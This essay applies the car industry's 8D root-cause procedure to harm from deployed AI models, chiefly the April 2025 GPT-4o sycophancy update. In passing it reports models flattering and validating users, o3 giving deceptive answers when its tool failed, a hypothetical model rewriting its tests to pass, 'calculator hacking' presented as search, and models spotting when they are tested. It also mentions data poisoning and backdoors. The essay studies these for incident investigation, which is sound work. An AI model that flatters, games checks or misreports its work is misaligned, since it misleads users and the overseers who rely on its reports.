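# Tracing harm from deployed AI models to causes in data, training or deployment

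## How car suppliers trace a defect that reached the customer

When a deployed AI model does harm, the company that released it needs to know what in the data, training or deployment produced the behaviour, and why its checks didn't stop it before it reached a user. Car suppliers have answered the same two questions about brake parts, switches and cables for some forty years, using a written procedure with numbered steps. Much of what follows is modelled on that procedure, so this section first describes how car suppliers use it.

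For comparison, developers make a language model in stages. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and code, which is called pretraining. They then train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and the training process adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) towards whatever earned more. Before release, staff and sometimes outside testers evaluate the model for ability and for dangerous or dishonest behaviour. The product also has parts outside the weights. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions ahead of the user's message, and a harness, the software around the model, supplies tools, memory and more instructions. After release, automatic monitors and human reviewers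 check some of the traffic. A fault can enter at any of these stages, and most of them also offer a chance to catch one.

A car part has a similar history of design, tooling, machining, inspection and assembly, then years on the road. When a customer complains, the supplier's engineers trace the problem back through these stages.

### The Eight Disciplines

Car suppliers use a procedure called the Eight Disciplines, or 8D. According to *8D*, a guide by the consultancy Quality-One, Ford developed it in the 1980s under the name Team Oriented Problem Solving. Other accounts trace it to an earlier US government military standard, numbered 1520. *Process Improvement Using Selected Quality Management Methods* (Prajová, Lestyánszka Škůrková and Praj, 2024) dates that standard to after the Second World War, while *Application of the 8D Methodology in the Automotive Industry* (Milanović, Đurić and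 Ruso) dates it to during the war. All of these sources credit Ford with turning the method into what suppliers now use.

In the first step, D0, someone records the symptoms, decides whether the problem needs a team, and takes any emergency action that will stop further damage. D1 forms the team, which should draw on several departments and include people with the authority to change things. In D2 the team describes the problem as exactly as it can, leaving out suspected causes. Nexteer (2018), a maker of steering systems, trains its own suppliers on this step with sample problem statements. "Noisy pump" is among the worst. A much better one records that a General Motors quality engineer heard a thumping noise from a single half-shaft at ten in the morning on 5 June, and adds the part number, the plant and the date of manufacture on the label.

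D3 is containment, a temporary measure that protects the customer while the cause is unknown. The supplier quarantines its stock, sorts the parts already in transit or at the customer's plant, and recalls parts if it must. The team also has to verify that the containment works, which is easy to forget in a hurry. In D4 the team then looks for the root cause and for the check that failed to catch the defect. In D5 it chooses permanent corrective actions and tries them out, sometimes in a small pilot, to check that they solve the problem without creating another. In D6 it puts them into production and collects data on whether the defect has gone. In D7 it applies the correction to similar products, lines and plants and revises the working documents. In D8 the supplier closes the file and thanks the team.

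The order of D3 and D4 matters because a supplier has to protect its customers without waiting to understand what went wrong.

### Escape points and chains of "why"

Car suppliers call a defect an escape if it passes every check and reaches the customer. (This is unrelated to an AI model getting out of a test environment.) The escape point is the earliest check that should have caught the defect but did not. Prajová and colleagues define it as the first control point after the root cause. Suppose a drill at the first station makes a bad hole, and inspectors at the second station, the fifth station and the factory gate could all have found it. The escape point is the second station, because a working check there would have made the later ones unnecessary.

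AllAboutLean's *The Eight Disciplines Problem Solving (8D)*, a guide for production engineers, notes that some versions of 8D leave out escape points and suggests that they were a later addition. According to the guide, a better check is useful even if a team thinks it has removed the cause for good and left nothing to find, because the defect may return despite the correction and other defects nobody has noticed may be getting past the same check.

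So the investigation has to branch. Siemens' *8D report*, a guide from a seller of quality software, describes two paths within D4, one for why the defect occurred and one for why it escaped to the customer, and tells the team to run a separate series of "why" questions down each. Nexteer and the training arm of the British motor trade association, in SMMT Industry Forum's *Non Conformance Management* (2018), add a third. The three branches are:

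- the occurrence cause, which produced the defect;
- the non-detection cause, which explains why a check failed to catch it;
- the systemic cause, meaning the rule, incentive or management practice that allowed both the defect and the missed check.

Firms define the systemic branch differently. SMMT Industry Forum ties it to failures of planning and detection, while Nexteer ties it to whatever allowed the defect to arise. Nexteer also has a working rule that is more useful than either definition. The systemic branch starts from the root causes found in the other two branches and asks why the organisation let them exist.

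The team builds the chain with the five whys, a technique from Toyota. It asks why the problem happened, answers with a fact, asks why that fact was so, and continues until it reaches something whose removal would stop the problem from recurring. Five is only a rule of thumb. If a question has several true answers, the chain splits and the team follows each one. To test a finished chain, the team reads it backwards with "therefore" between the links; a step that sounds odd in that direction usually contains a gap. In a stricter, experimental test, the team should be able to turn the problem on and off by introducing and removing the supposed cause. Nexteer also does not accept "human error" as a final answer, because people will always make errors and retraining them leaves the reason for the error in place. It puts the accuracy of human visual inspection at 85 per cent, which is a good argument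 against adding another inspector as the remedy.

Nexteer's example is a steering rack whose joint with the inner tie rod was losing torque. On the occurrence branch, a chamfer (a bevelled edge at the thread) was too small because the part had shifted during drilling. The clamps had held the part too weakly because air pressure had dropped, owing to leaks, plugs in the bleeder holes and heavy demand with the plant at full capacity. On the non-detection branch, inspectors measured the chamfer too seldom and with a poor gauge, and the plant's process statistics did not reflect unusual disturbances such as a fall in pressure. On the systemic branch, the process planners had rated the chamfer as low severity, so it had received little control.

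Each branch led to its own corrections. The machine now shuts down when pressure falls below 90 pounds per square inch. The plant redesigned the gauge and increased inspections from twice a shift to twice an hour. The planners were to revise their risk analysis, with a note that severity should reflect the trouble a defect causes at the next station as well as for the final customer. If the team had stopped at the leaking air line, a small chamfer with another cause would still have passed the gauge.

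### What the problem is, and what it is not

Before a team can ask why a defect occurred, it has to narrow down the possible causes, mainly with an is/is-not table. One column records which object has which defect, where, since when, and how many are affected. The other records what the problem could have been but is not, such as a sister product without the defect or an earlier month without complaints. Keenfinity's *Problem Solving Approach* (2025), a company manual in the Bosch tradition, gives two rules for comparing the columns. There must be at least one difference between the "is" and the "is not", because otherwise the unaffected items would have the defect too. At least one thing must also have changed, or the problem would always have been there.

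A completed report by Smiths Interconnect (2018), which supplies connectors to the space industry, shows how such a table can help a team narrow down a cause. Customers kept finding small cracks in the plastic female insulators of one connector family, but not in the male insulators of that family or the female insulators of a related one. The engineers found no difference between the manufacturing steps for the male and female parts, but only the cracking part had a raised ending edge. The original designers had added the edge to hold liquid epoxy, and it stayed on the drawing after the factory switched to solid preforms. The team proposed removing it.

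Keenfinity's rule about change works less well in this case. The company had shipped the connectors since 1994, and the first recorded crack dates from 2008. The report does not date the switch to preforms, so it is unclear whether the switch explains why no cracks were recorded for fourteen years. There may also have been more than one cause, since a laboratory analysis found that a female connector sample was insufficiently cured. A difference like this is only a lead until the team can use it to make the crack appear and disappear.

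### Preventing a defect and detecting it

Suppliers also try to foresee failures before production starts. In a failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, a team lists the ways in which each step could go wrong and rates every one from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity measures how bad the effect would be. Occurrence measures how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection measures how likely the existing checks are to miss it, so that 10 is the bad end of this scale as well. The traditional summary is the product of the ratings, the risk priority number:

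risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

In an invented example, a hole bored too narrow is rated 7 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 224. A better cutting tool that lowers occurrence to 2 would bring the product down to 112, and so would a better gauge that lowers detection to 4. Despite the equal scores, only the tool reduces the number of bad parts the plant makes. The gauge helps the plant find more of them, but it has to work every day. Engineers therefore generally prefer prevention and keep detection as a backup.

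Multiplying the ratings can also rank a nuisance above a failure that could kill. The failure scores 40 if it is rated 10 for severity and 2 on each of the other scales, while a nuisance rated 4 for severity and 5 on the others scores 100. Companies therefore also consider severity separately. At Nexteer, issues with a severity of 9 or 10 typically go to a product safety committee. In 2019 the American and German industry associations replaced the multiplied score in their joint FMEA handbook with a priority table that gives severity the most weight.

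An FMEA helps prevent only the failures it lists. In another of Nexteer's cases, a steering column would not lock in two of its tilt positions because the shift lever got in the way. The assembly line did test the tilt function, and the test may have worked perfectly, but workers fitted the lever at a later station, so the test didn't check the product as the customer would receive it. Nobody had moved the test because the FMEA listed no failures that fitting the lever could cause, since none had ever happened.

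### A tapered hole, a noisy motor and the wrong cables

Prajová and colleagues followed one complaint through all eight steps at Knott, a brake manufacturer in western Slovakia. A customer sent back a delivery of 627 brake brackets because it could not press the next part into a hole 30 millimetres wide. Milling had left the hole tapered. For containment, Knott and the customer agreed on a different tolerance, under which 605 of the 627 brackets were usable. (The paper gives the old range as 29.997 to 30.030 millimetres and the new one as 30.000 to 30.021, which would have made the requirement tighter. The two look swapped, since the narrower range is the standard tolerance for a hole of this class.)

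On the occurrence branch, the team listed possible causes under material, people, tools, environment and machinery, and eliminated them until only the cutter remained. Knott had been using a universal cutter where the hole called for a finishing cutter, which costs over €100 instead of €30 and adds €1.68 to the machining cost of each piece. The written chain of whys is poor because it goes from the tapered hole to an unsuitable tool, then to a hole out of specification, then back to an unsuitable tool. The results after the cutter was changed are better evidence, since the tapered hole turned up only twice in a month of monitoring. Prajová and colleagues describe this as a fall from 627 defects to 2. The comparison is loose, because 627 was the size of a whole returned delivery and they do not give the month's output, but the cutter was very probably the cause, or most of it.

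The team left the non-detection branch empty. It ruled out damaged and unfinished workpieces because an inspection follows every operation and would have stopped them, yet the brackets with tapered holes had gone through that same inspection. Since the hole is made in the first operation, the likely escape point is the check directly after it, and a team filling in this branch would have started there. It would have asked whether the inspector measured the hole or only looked at it, and at what depth, since a tapered hole can have the right diameter at its mouth and the wrong one further in. It would also have asked whether the inspector measured every bracket or only a sample. If the gauge could not show a taper, the team would have needed to find out who had chosen it and whether the FMEA listed a taper among the possible failures.

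A systemic branch would also have covered why Knott used a general-purpose cutter on a hole with such a tight tolerance. Prajová and colleagues give part of the answer when they note that the universal cutter suited the plant's varied production. The published correction changes the tool but not the inspection, so if a finishing cutter wears out early, any tapered holes will go through the same check that missed the earlier ones.

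Milanović and colleagues describe a case with both branches filled in, at a Serbian maker of electric motors for car windows. The customer found the window lifters 10 decibels louder than the upper limit. The company at once added noise tests on the line and inspected its stock, the customer's stock and the goods in transit. On the occurrence branch, the engineers traced the noise to a damaged screw on the motor's armature, and the damage to the machine that cut the screw. On the non-detection branch, they found that the line tested every lifter without a load. The noise arose under load, and only the laboratory tested for that, on samples. The company repaired the machine and scheduled frequent checks of it, greatly increased noise testing under load, and did the same on its other lines. The case does not extend to the systemic cause, which would explain why the line test was designed without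 a load.

The same paper describes another case, in which a cable maker sent Mercedes-Benz 60 packages of black cables although the order called for several colours. Receiving inspection had noticed that the plastic was the wrong colour, but with a delivery date approaching, the production supervisor consulted two managers and used it anyway. When the team asked "why was the problem not discovered?", it traced the answer through a wrong purchase order and an outdated stock database to a storekeeper on sick leave. This explains why the wrong plastic was ordered, so it belongs on the occurrence branch. Inspection had discovered the problem, and the supervisor overruled inspection. Of the five corrective measures, only a check that workers know the procedure for disputed situations comes close to addressing that decision. The others concern stock levels, training of stand-ins and copying a supervisor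 in on orders.

### One page by tomorrow

Thin reports are a common complaint about 8D. Milanović and colleagues write that companies often treat the method as a one-page form due within 24 hours, although a team can finish some steps in a few hours while others may take weeks. A day is enough to quarantine stock and write down what the customer saw, but seldom enough to turn a defect on and off.

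The connector report has a more realistic timeline. Smiths Interconnect checked its stock within days of opening the file in November 2018, was still running vibration tests the following June, and scheduled the insulator redesign to run into the autumn of 2019. The form ends with a scoring sheet on which the root cause of the defect and the root cause of the non-detection are worth three points each. A shallow cause or a hypothesis scores zero. On this sheet, the brake bracket report would lose all three points for non-detection.

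Most large carmakers expect their suppliers to be certified to IATF 16949, a quality standard issued by a task force of carmakers and trade associations. Its clause on problem solving, as SMMT Industry Forum reproduces it, does not mention the 8D method but requires nearly the same steps. Suppliers need defined approaches for problems of different types and sizes, containment, a root cause analysis with its method and results on record, and systemic corrective actions that take account of similar products and processes. They must also verify that the actions worked and update documents such as the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

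Auditors hold the supplier's management to a similar discipline. Under the rules in force in 2018, a supplier with a major audit finding had 20 days to show an immediate correction and a root cause, and 60 days to show systemic corrective actions and proof that they worked. An auditor then returned to the site within 90 days, and the supplier lost its certificate if it had not carried out its plan effectively.

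Amtivo, a certification company, lists the standard's problem-solving clause among the five that auditors most often write up as major failures, typically because a supplier closed a problem without finding its root cause or checking the fix. A specialist quoted in CQI's *Standards and nonconformity in the automotive sector* calls the failure to deal with underlying issues "an all-too-common problem". IATF (2026) plans to publish a second edition of the standard in mid-2027, which will add stronger requirements for embedded software.

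### The switch that kept its number

These methods work only if investigators can tell which parts are which, so IATF 16949 requires traceability. Quality System Analysist's *IATF16949 {8.5.2 } IDENTIFICATION AND TRACEABILITY* (2024) reproduces the standard's wording, which gives the purpose as finding "clear start and stop points" for suspect products already with customers. University of Tennessee CIS's *Top Findings During IATF16949:2016 Transition Audits* adds that tracing must work by manufactured lot throughout the supply chain. With such records, a supplier can recall three days' production instead of three years'. The records also supply the dates for the is/is-not table.

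General Motors lost a date of this kind in 2006. Since 2002 it had fitted small cars, including the Saturn Ion and later the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. In a 2015 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the company acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have caused or contributed to the airbags' failure.

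In April 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a replacement for new cars. The new switch had a longer plunger, so it took much more force to turn. He also kept the old part number, against the company's accepted practice. After that, nobody could tell a dangerous switch from a safe one without taking it apart.

The investigators later had a very good is/is-not table. In Cobalts the airbag failures seemed to stop with the 2007 model year. In the spring of 2012 engineers visiting a salvage yard noticed how easily a key turned, and sent a colleague to buy fishing scales to measure the force. They returned in May with proper instruments and found that most of the older cars fell below specification, while cars built after some point in 2006 met it. By Keenfinity's rule, something had to have changed. But the older and newer switches had the same part number, and when the investigator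 asked the switch engineer about changes, he said there had been none that mattered. The explanation came from outside the company in April 2013, when a lawyer for a crash victim's family showed the engineer x-ray photographs of two switches, one with a visibly shorter plunger.

An investigation commissioned by General Motors, quoted in Fortune (2014), blamed the engineer's decision about the part number for keeping investigators from the truth for years. He has said under oath that he does not remember making that decision. The Department of Justice's account also faults others at the company. General Motors had documented the change to the switch internally, and an engineering note of March 2007 recorded the increase in force. By the spring of 2012 its engineers also knew that a loose switch could disable the airbags, which was reason enough to act. Some staff nevertheless wanted a "complete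 root cause" that would explain why the newer cars were safe, as well as an affordable remedy and enough spare parts, before they announced anything, so containment waited until the end of D4, the root-cause step of 8D. The first recall came in February 2014.

Changing a part without changing its part number, the practice that caught General Motors out, was not confined to one engineer. Rodney O'Neal, chief executive of Delphi, which made the switch, told a Senate hearing in July 2014 that carmakers had asked Delphi for 120,000 engineering changes in the previous year. Amend (2014) reported in *GM, Delphi Testify on Ignition Switch; Industry Issue May Exist* that only 40 per cent of those changes came with a new part number.

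## Applying the method to an AI model: where causes arise and where checks sit

An investigator applying the suppliers' procedure to an AI model has three places to look, which cover nearly all causes. A data cause is in the examples the model learned from. A training cause is in how the developers trained it, for instance in a reward signal that scored the wrong thing. A deployment cause is outside the trained weights, in the system prompt, the harness, the serving software, the tools, the safeguards or the setting of use. Combining these three types of cause with the three branches of a supplier's investigation gives a grid of nine cells.

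| | Occurrence: what produced the behaviour | Non-detection: why the checks missed it | Systemic: what allowed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Planted training examples teach a financial assistant to recommend a fraudulent product | The data filter looks for personal details and explicit material, not for product recommendations | Nobody has to record where bought-in training data came from |
| Training | A scorer gives full marks to code that passes its tests, even if the model has rewritten the tests | The pre-release evaluation scores code in the same way | The team that builds practice tasks has a quota to meet and no outside reviewer |
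| Deployment | A bug in a coding tool deletes the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | Staff used a different build, and the bug appeared only in sessions left idle | Changes to the tool could go to all users at once |

The training row is made up. The data row extends an imaginary incident that *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses to show how an investigation might run.

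The deployment row describes a real bug. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, that was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. Instead it cleared the reasoning at every later turn as well, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive", as Anthropic put it (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to InfoQ (2026), the bug appeared only in those idle sessions, and Anthropic's own staff were using different builds. The systemic cell is an inference from the remedy, as Anthropic has promised more gradual rollouts. The Decoder reports that customers who used the models directly through the company's programming interface were not affected. This is a good is/is-not comparison because it suggests, before anyone has found the bug, that the weights are not the cause.

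Each cause goes in the row for the stage where it arose. The non-detection cell in that row covers every check that missed the cause, including checks at later stages. For example, a bad reward signal and the live monitor that failed to detect its effects belong in the same row. Some incidents need several rows, and their causes may interact.

Most of the causes that Dehghantanha and Homayoun list are attacks, such as poisoned data, hidden backdoors and malicious instructions planted in a prompt. They also include a null hypothesis, that the model works as built and does harm without any attacker. A lab investigating its own product should probably start with that hypothesis.

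### The checks in order

A defect in the data can meet six checks, in this order:

1. Data filtering, in which developers remove unwanted material before training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists filters for personal information and for harmful content such as sexual material involving minors.
2. Monitoring during training, in which people or automatic monitors read what the model does in its practice tasks.
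3. Pre-release evaluation, which includes fixed sets of test prompts, hands-on testing by staff, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.
4. Trial release to some users. In an A/B test, a small group gets the new model and the company compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Staff may also use the model first.
5. Live monitoring of ordinary traffic.
6. User complaints.

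Labs have been strengthening several of these checks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use, followed by a period of restricted internal use. Automatic monitors cover all tool use inside and outside the company, and the internal monitors page staff who can stop a job.

Complaints can also be better evidence than their place at the bottom suggests. InfoQ reports that during the Claude Code trouble, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that the model had switched from researching first to editing first.

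A car supplier finishes its checks before delivery, but the last three checks on this list need real users, so a lab that catches a defect in a trial has already exposed some people to it. The number of checks a defect goes through also depends on where it enters. A faulty reward signal does not pass through the data filter. A new system prompt bypasses training and may get only a light evaluation. One of the Claude Code faults was a prompt change that lowered quality by 3 per cent, and Anthropic's evaluations were too narrow to detect the drop. Anthropic now says it will run a broader set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

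To find the escape point, the investigator moves down this list from the stage where the cause arose. Deciding which check should have caught the defect takes some judgement. For example, it is fair to expect flattery to be caught by an evaluation of the model's manner, but not by a filter for personal details.

### Borderline cases

Some causes seem to fit two rows, for example when a system prompt sets off a tendency the model has already learned. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses and 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, which works out at nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. Gizmodo reports that when OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning,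 it found a reward signal that scored answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. Before that, the personality's system prompt had looked like the cause, because it called for playful language.

Investigators can settle such a case by changing one thing at a time. If the behaviour stops when the same weights get a different prompt, the prompt goes in the deployment row. If it also stops when an earlier model gets the same prompt, the newer model has learned a tendency that needs an entry under training or data. Both entries are correct, but fixing only the prompt leaves the tendency in place. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, because it had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The company has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training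 data, so for later models this may have become a data cause as well.

A fault in text that the model learned to imitate is a data cause. If the model learned from a score, a fault in the task or the scoring is a training cause. A faulty training environment (a practice task with automatic scoring) therefore belongs under training, even though it looks like data because someone collected the tasks. User ratings used as a reward also count as training, although engineers would call them data. Documents that a model looks up while answering belong under deployment, because the model never learned from them.

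A gap in the training tasks may have contributed to deceptive answers from OpenAI's earlier model o3. When its browsing tool was broken, o3 gave deceptive answers in 61 per cent of test cases. OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks with broken tools, rewarded it for reporting the failure, and measured a rate of 11 per cent. Much else changed between the two models, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

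A missing safeguard is the easiest cause to list, because some safeguard could have stopped almost any incident. Its classification depends on whether it would have limited what the system could do or only detected what it did. If a financial assistant can move money without the client's approval, the missing approval step is an occurrence cause in the deployment row. If a monitor would only have raised an alert, its absence is a non-detection cause, in the row for whatever it would have detected. In both cases the model's own behaviour still needs an entry, or every harm will be attributed to a lack of supervision.

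### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. On the night of Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to contain the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

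OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In the first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much fuller and supplies most of this grid:

| | Occurrence | Non-detection | Systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Fresher data, a possible contributor | Looked beneficial on its own | None given |
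| Training | A new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped to weaken the main reward signal | No test for flattery; good offline results; a user trial that measured approval | Problems of personality did not formally block a release |
| Deployment | Changes to memory, a possible contributor | Looked beneficial on its own | None given |

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

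This is a plausible occurrence cause, but by the suppliers' standard OpenAI had not proved it. The company does not report in either account that it retrained the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. It called the explanation an early assessment. Restoring the old version showed only that something in the update had made the flattery worse.

The old version, from March, was not a clean comparison either. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that chief executive Sam Altman was already getting puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. After the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March version OpenAI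 had just restored. If the behaviour was there before April, the reward signal added in April cannot be its whole cause.

The non-detection branch is better documented. OpenAI had tested each change separately before combining them. The combined model then did well on the offline evaluations (fixed sets of prompts), including those for behaviour. None of the evaluations used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related matters such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company's safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

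The A/B test was narrow, but a worse problem was that it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, while the new reward signal was also based on thumbs ratings. A model trained to win approval was likely to do well in such a test for the same reason that it flattered people. The Serbian motor maker that tested its window lifters without a load could at least have caught a noise that was always there, but in OpenAI's test the defect counted in the model's favour.

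OpenAI wrote that some human testers had found the model slightly "off", but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The grid entry depends on which account is right. If the testers were only vaguely uneasy, the check was weak. If they had identified the flattery, the check worked and management overruled it, as the cable maker's supervisor overruled receiving inspection, and the cause is systemic. In both cases, the escape point is the pre-release evaluation of behaviour, the first check after training that should have measured flattery.

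OpenAI has admitted that it weighed the testers' impressions against good numbers and made "the wrong call". Under its new rule, problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or based on testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, let volunteers try updates early in some cases, and describe known limitations with each update. These changes address the systemic cause better than a new test alone would have, because there will probably be no test for the next unwanted trait either.

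Another incentive, which OpenAI does not discuss in either of its accounts, was user retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team, and that the flattering version had done well on it. OpenAI's spokesperson told them that return visits show the product is useful. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo with a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. A rule that lets testers block a release is most useful, and hardest to apply, when somebody is pressing for growth.

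### After the rollback

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. In offline tests, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials on real traffic, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. The system card does not make clear whether OpenAI used the same scorer in training and in these tests. If it did, part of the measured improvement may come from GPT-5 learning to get better scores without becoming less sycophantic.

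In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. The company has since added searches for talk of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, cut by 65 to 80 per cent the responses to people in distress that fell short of the company's standard.

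OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back because some paying users missed its warmth. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Many private suits have been joined in one California proceeding. Among other things, the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI describes the flattery as a side effect of a badly balanced reward. If the states can prove their claim, the main cause would move into the systemic column.

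### How a model differs from a part

An inspector at the brake manufacturer Knott could compare a hole with a drawing that gave its width to a thousandth of a millimetre. OpenAI has the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In April 2025 it explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but it set no tolerance, and OpenAI had not turned that passage into a release test. Even with a test, people disagree about how much warmth is too much. The trial users liked the flattering version, and some customers found GPT-5 cold. Such a document also leaves out much of what a model does. It is unlikely, for example, to cover mentions of goblins. So before asking why a behaviour occurred, a lab may have to decide whether it is a defect, using a document the lab wrote itself.

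Defective parts come in batches, so when Knott's customer returned one delivery of brackets, others may have been fine. An update to a model's weights reaches everyone who uses that model, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. A mistake therefore spreads faster, but it is also easier to contain. OpenAI replaced the model in about a day, without the garage visits needed to replace a car part.

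With an AI model, however, the investigator has no unaffected batch to compare with the faulty one, so the "is not" column has to come from earlier versions, other products that use the same weights, or users outside a trial. That requires knowing which version someone was using. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same public name, much as General Motors kept one part number for two switches. OpenAI's staff could tell the March and April versions apart because they were called GG and HH internally. Outsiders have a harder time, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable record that links an observed behaviour to the exact model version and settings that produced it.

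The brackets also differ from a model in that each one either fits or does not. A model given the same prompt twice may behave well once and badly once, so its defects have to be measured as rates. Even a low rate can involve many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which came to 560,000 people.

Ordinary safety tests are a poor guide to such rates, because developers fill them with deliberately difficult prompts. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI set out an alternative. It takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another, and counts the bad ones. The sample limits what this can find. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of replies, the chance of seeing no example in *n* independent replies is

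(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

OpenAI puts the lowest rate the method can detect at about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs at that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example, and it takes about 600,000 replies to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. If a failure occurs once in ten million replies, a sample of a million has a 90 per cent chance of containing no example.

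Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked the forecasts against what happened after release. Where a type of misbehaviour had changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Its worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the real figure was 35.2. The team thinks this was mainly because the replay did not fully reproduce the conditions of the live product. A larger sample alone would not have prevented the problem with the GPT-4o update. Its flattery was common enough to annoy people within hours, but OpenAI had no check that counted it as a fault.

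Finally, a model, unlike a bracket, may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labelled traditional evaluations as tests almost every time, but did so for only 5.4 per cent of real traffic and 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations. In this respect at least, testing a model on replayed conversations is close to checking it in real use.

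## Limiting the harm, stating the problem and keeping the evidence

A lab that learns its model is doing harm has to limit the harm before it knows the cause, as a car supplier does in D3. It has to choose its method carefully, because most ways of stopping a fault make it harder to study afterwards.

### Choosing a containment measure

A lab usually has four measures to choose from. The speeds below are rough estimates, except for the rollback.

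| Measure | Speed | Side effects | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Can make unrelated answers worse | The fault may vanish from live traffic while the weights still have it |
| Switch off a feature | Minutes, if it has a switch | Users lose the feature | Allows a before-and-after comparison |
| Add a filter | Hours to days, since someone has to write and test it | Blocks some good replies and misses some bad ones | The model keeps producing the fault, so staff can log it |
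| Return to an older model | About a day for GPT-4o | Users lose the improvements and get the old faults back | No new examples, and the lab must save the withdrawn weights |

With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the prompt first and then rolled back to the older model. According to OpenAI, the rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. This order made sense for users, but the April weights ran with the new prompt only briefly, and OpenAI has not published a measurement of how much the prompt helped.

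A prompt change is quick to make but hard to test. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an April 2026 instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing found no problems. Engineers found a 3 per cent drop in quality only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. An emergency prompt change will get much less testing.

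If an agent is moving money or deleting files, the lab should cut off its tools at once, even if that means losing evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, points out that this work needs engineers who know how such systems are deployed. The lawyers and publicists whom insurers send in after a data breach can't do it.

There is little evidence on which measure works best. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the responses to AI incidents in 6,893 database entries, but they recorded only what one media article per entry reported. They did not check whether anyone had carried out the response or whether it had helped. A lab therefore has to test its own containment measures by comparing how often the fault occurs before and after they are applied.

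### How a prompt can hide a fault in the weights

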